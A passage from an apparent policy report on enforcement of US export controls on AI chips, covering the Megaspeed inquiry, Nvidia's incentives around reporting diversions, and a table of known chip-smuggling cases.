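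The two men also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Teter said that he told Huang "right away", but Huang testified that he was not immediately aware of it. Written records might settle the matter, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) notes that Huang routinely deletes his messages. The duty to keep transaction records may not help, because the reasons for dropping a customer may appear only in such messages.

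### Relying on a dominant seller

BIS needed Nvidia's help to investigate Megaspeed because only Nvidia could readily say how many of its chips the company had bought, directly and through server builders. But BIS could not ask for those records without showing Nvidia which customer it was investigating. Once BIS asked, Nvidia was its main source of information but also had a reason to protect itself, because evidence against Megaspeed might lead to questions about Nvidia's own review.

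Nvidia also has a commercial interest in whether chips are found to have been diverted. Megaspeed was a large customer, at $4.6 billion, and every confirmed diversion strengthens the case for tighter controls on Nvidia's other sales. Huang has complained that China's AI market, which he put at $50 billion, is "effectively closed" to American companies. Nvidia therefore has little reason to look for smuggled chips and some reason to doubt reports of them, though it may doubt them in good faith.

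Nvidia's dominance probably also discourages others from reporting. Server builders, distributors and cloud companies compete for Nvidia's chips, so a firm that reports one of Nvidia's favoured customers risks its own supply. A rival chip designer has less to lose, but it doesn't see who buys Nvidia's servers. There is no public example of Nvidia punishing a firm for going to BIS, but fear of retaliation alone could keep a small distributor quiet.

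Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked at the hearing whether such companies can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On the Megaspeed evidence, BIS would be unwise to count on a dominant seller to volunteer what it learns. Nvidia knew about the refused visit in June 2025 but did not share this useful fact while the government was investigating the same customer.

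Nvidia can fairly answer that the government didn't share what it knew either. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not share its national-security concerns with the company. Scott has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has issued since January 2025, which should show whether Nvidia received any warning.

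An early letter about Megaspeed would have stopped direct sales, or at least made them unlawful without a licence. But Megaspeed would have realised it was under suspicion as soon as an order failed to arrive, and might have cleared its site before agents got there. BIS had to choose between keeping chips from Megaspeed and trying to gather evidence. It waited until mid-2025, which let the purchases continue, and more than a year later there are no public charges.

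### Why the public cases are a poor sample

The public record of these cases is weak evidence of how much firms contribute to uncovering diversions. No public account traces the first lead to a manufacturer's own checks or to a competitor, but the record would look much the same if firms contributed a great deal.

Suppose smugglers attempt 200 diversions. In one scenario, sellers refuse 100 of the orders, firms quietly disclose 40 more, and agents find and prosecute six of the remaining 60. In another, sellers refuse two orders, firms disclose two, and agents prosecute six of the remaining 196. The public sees six cases in both scenarios, none of which began with a firm, although firms stopped or reported 70% of the attempts in the first and 2% in the second.

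BIS knows how many disclosures it has received about AI chips, but outsiders have no way to find out. BIS keeps disclosures confidential, most end without a fine, and any record of a refused order stays in the seller's files. The joint statement of November 2026 reports that 17 defendants have been charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the current administration, but it does not indicate how any of the investigations began.

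No informant is named in the Texas and California papers, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because prosecutors often have good reason to hide a source. This further limits what can be inferred from the five cases here. Singapore's began with a tip, and the total would rise to three if an insider or a company also tipped off agents in both the Texas and California cases.

Public cases may also overstate how quickly diversions come to light, because they exclude the diversions that nobody has found. IAPS estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled into China over two years. The Texas case and the servers that prosecutors have traced to China in the California case account for about 18,000 chips at most. Even if the estimate is several times too high, most diverted chips probably went through schemes that have not reached court.

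The late discoveries are more informative, because they don't depend on how many other cases exist. Huawei had its dies before TSMC reported, and prosecutors brought charges in California months after the servers had allegedly reached China. The Texas case is the only one in which agents clearly intercepted a large part of the goods. The chip numbers in the table are based on the prices assumed above, except for TSMC and Megaspeed.

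| Case | Who first had the information | Who told the government | How long it took | Chips moved by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Huawei | TSMC held the order files; TechInsights recognised the part | TSMC, after TechInsights told it | Possibly a year or more from the first orders | 2.9 million dies |
| Texas relabelling ring | The smugglers; perhaps sellers with odd buyers | Not public | Agents intercepted goods during a scheme of about seven months | At most 5,300 to 6,400, including attempts and seizures |
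| California server case | Alleged insiders at the server maker | Not public | Charges came about ten months after the main deliveries | About 11,700 allegedly sent to China; up to 57,000 sold to the buyer |
| Singapore servers | Unknown | An anonymous tipster, to Singapore | Not public | About 8,900 sent to Malaysia; final destination unclear |
| Megaspeed (no charges) | Commerce, by its own account | Nobody outside government, by the same account | Inquiry opened in 2024, a year or so after Megaspeed's founding | No confirmed diversions; about 136,000 reportedly imported into Malaysia |
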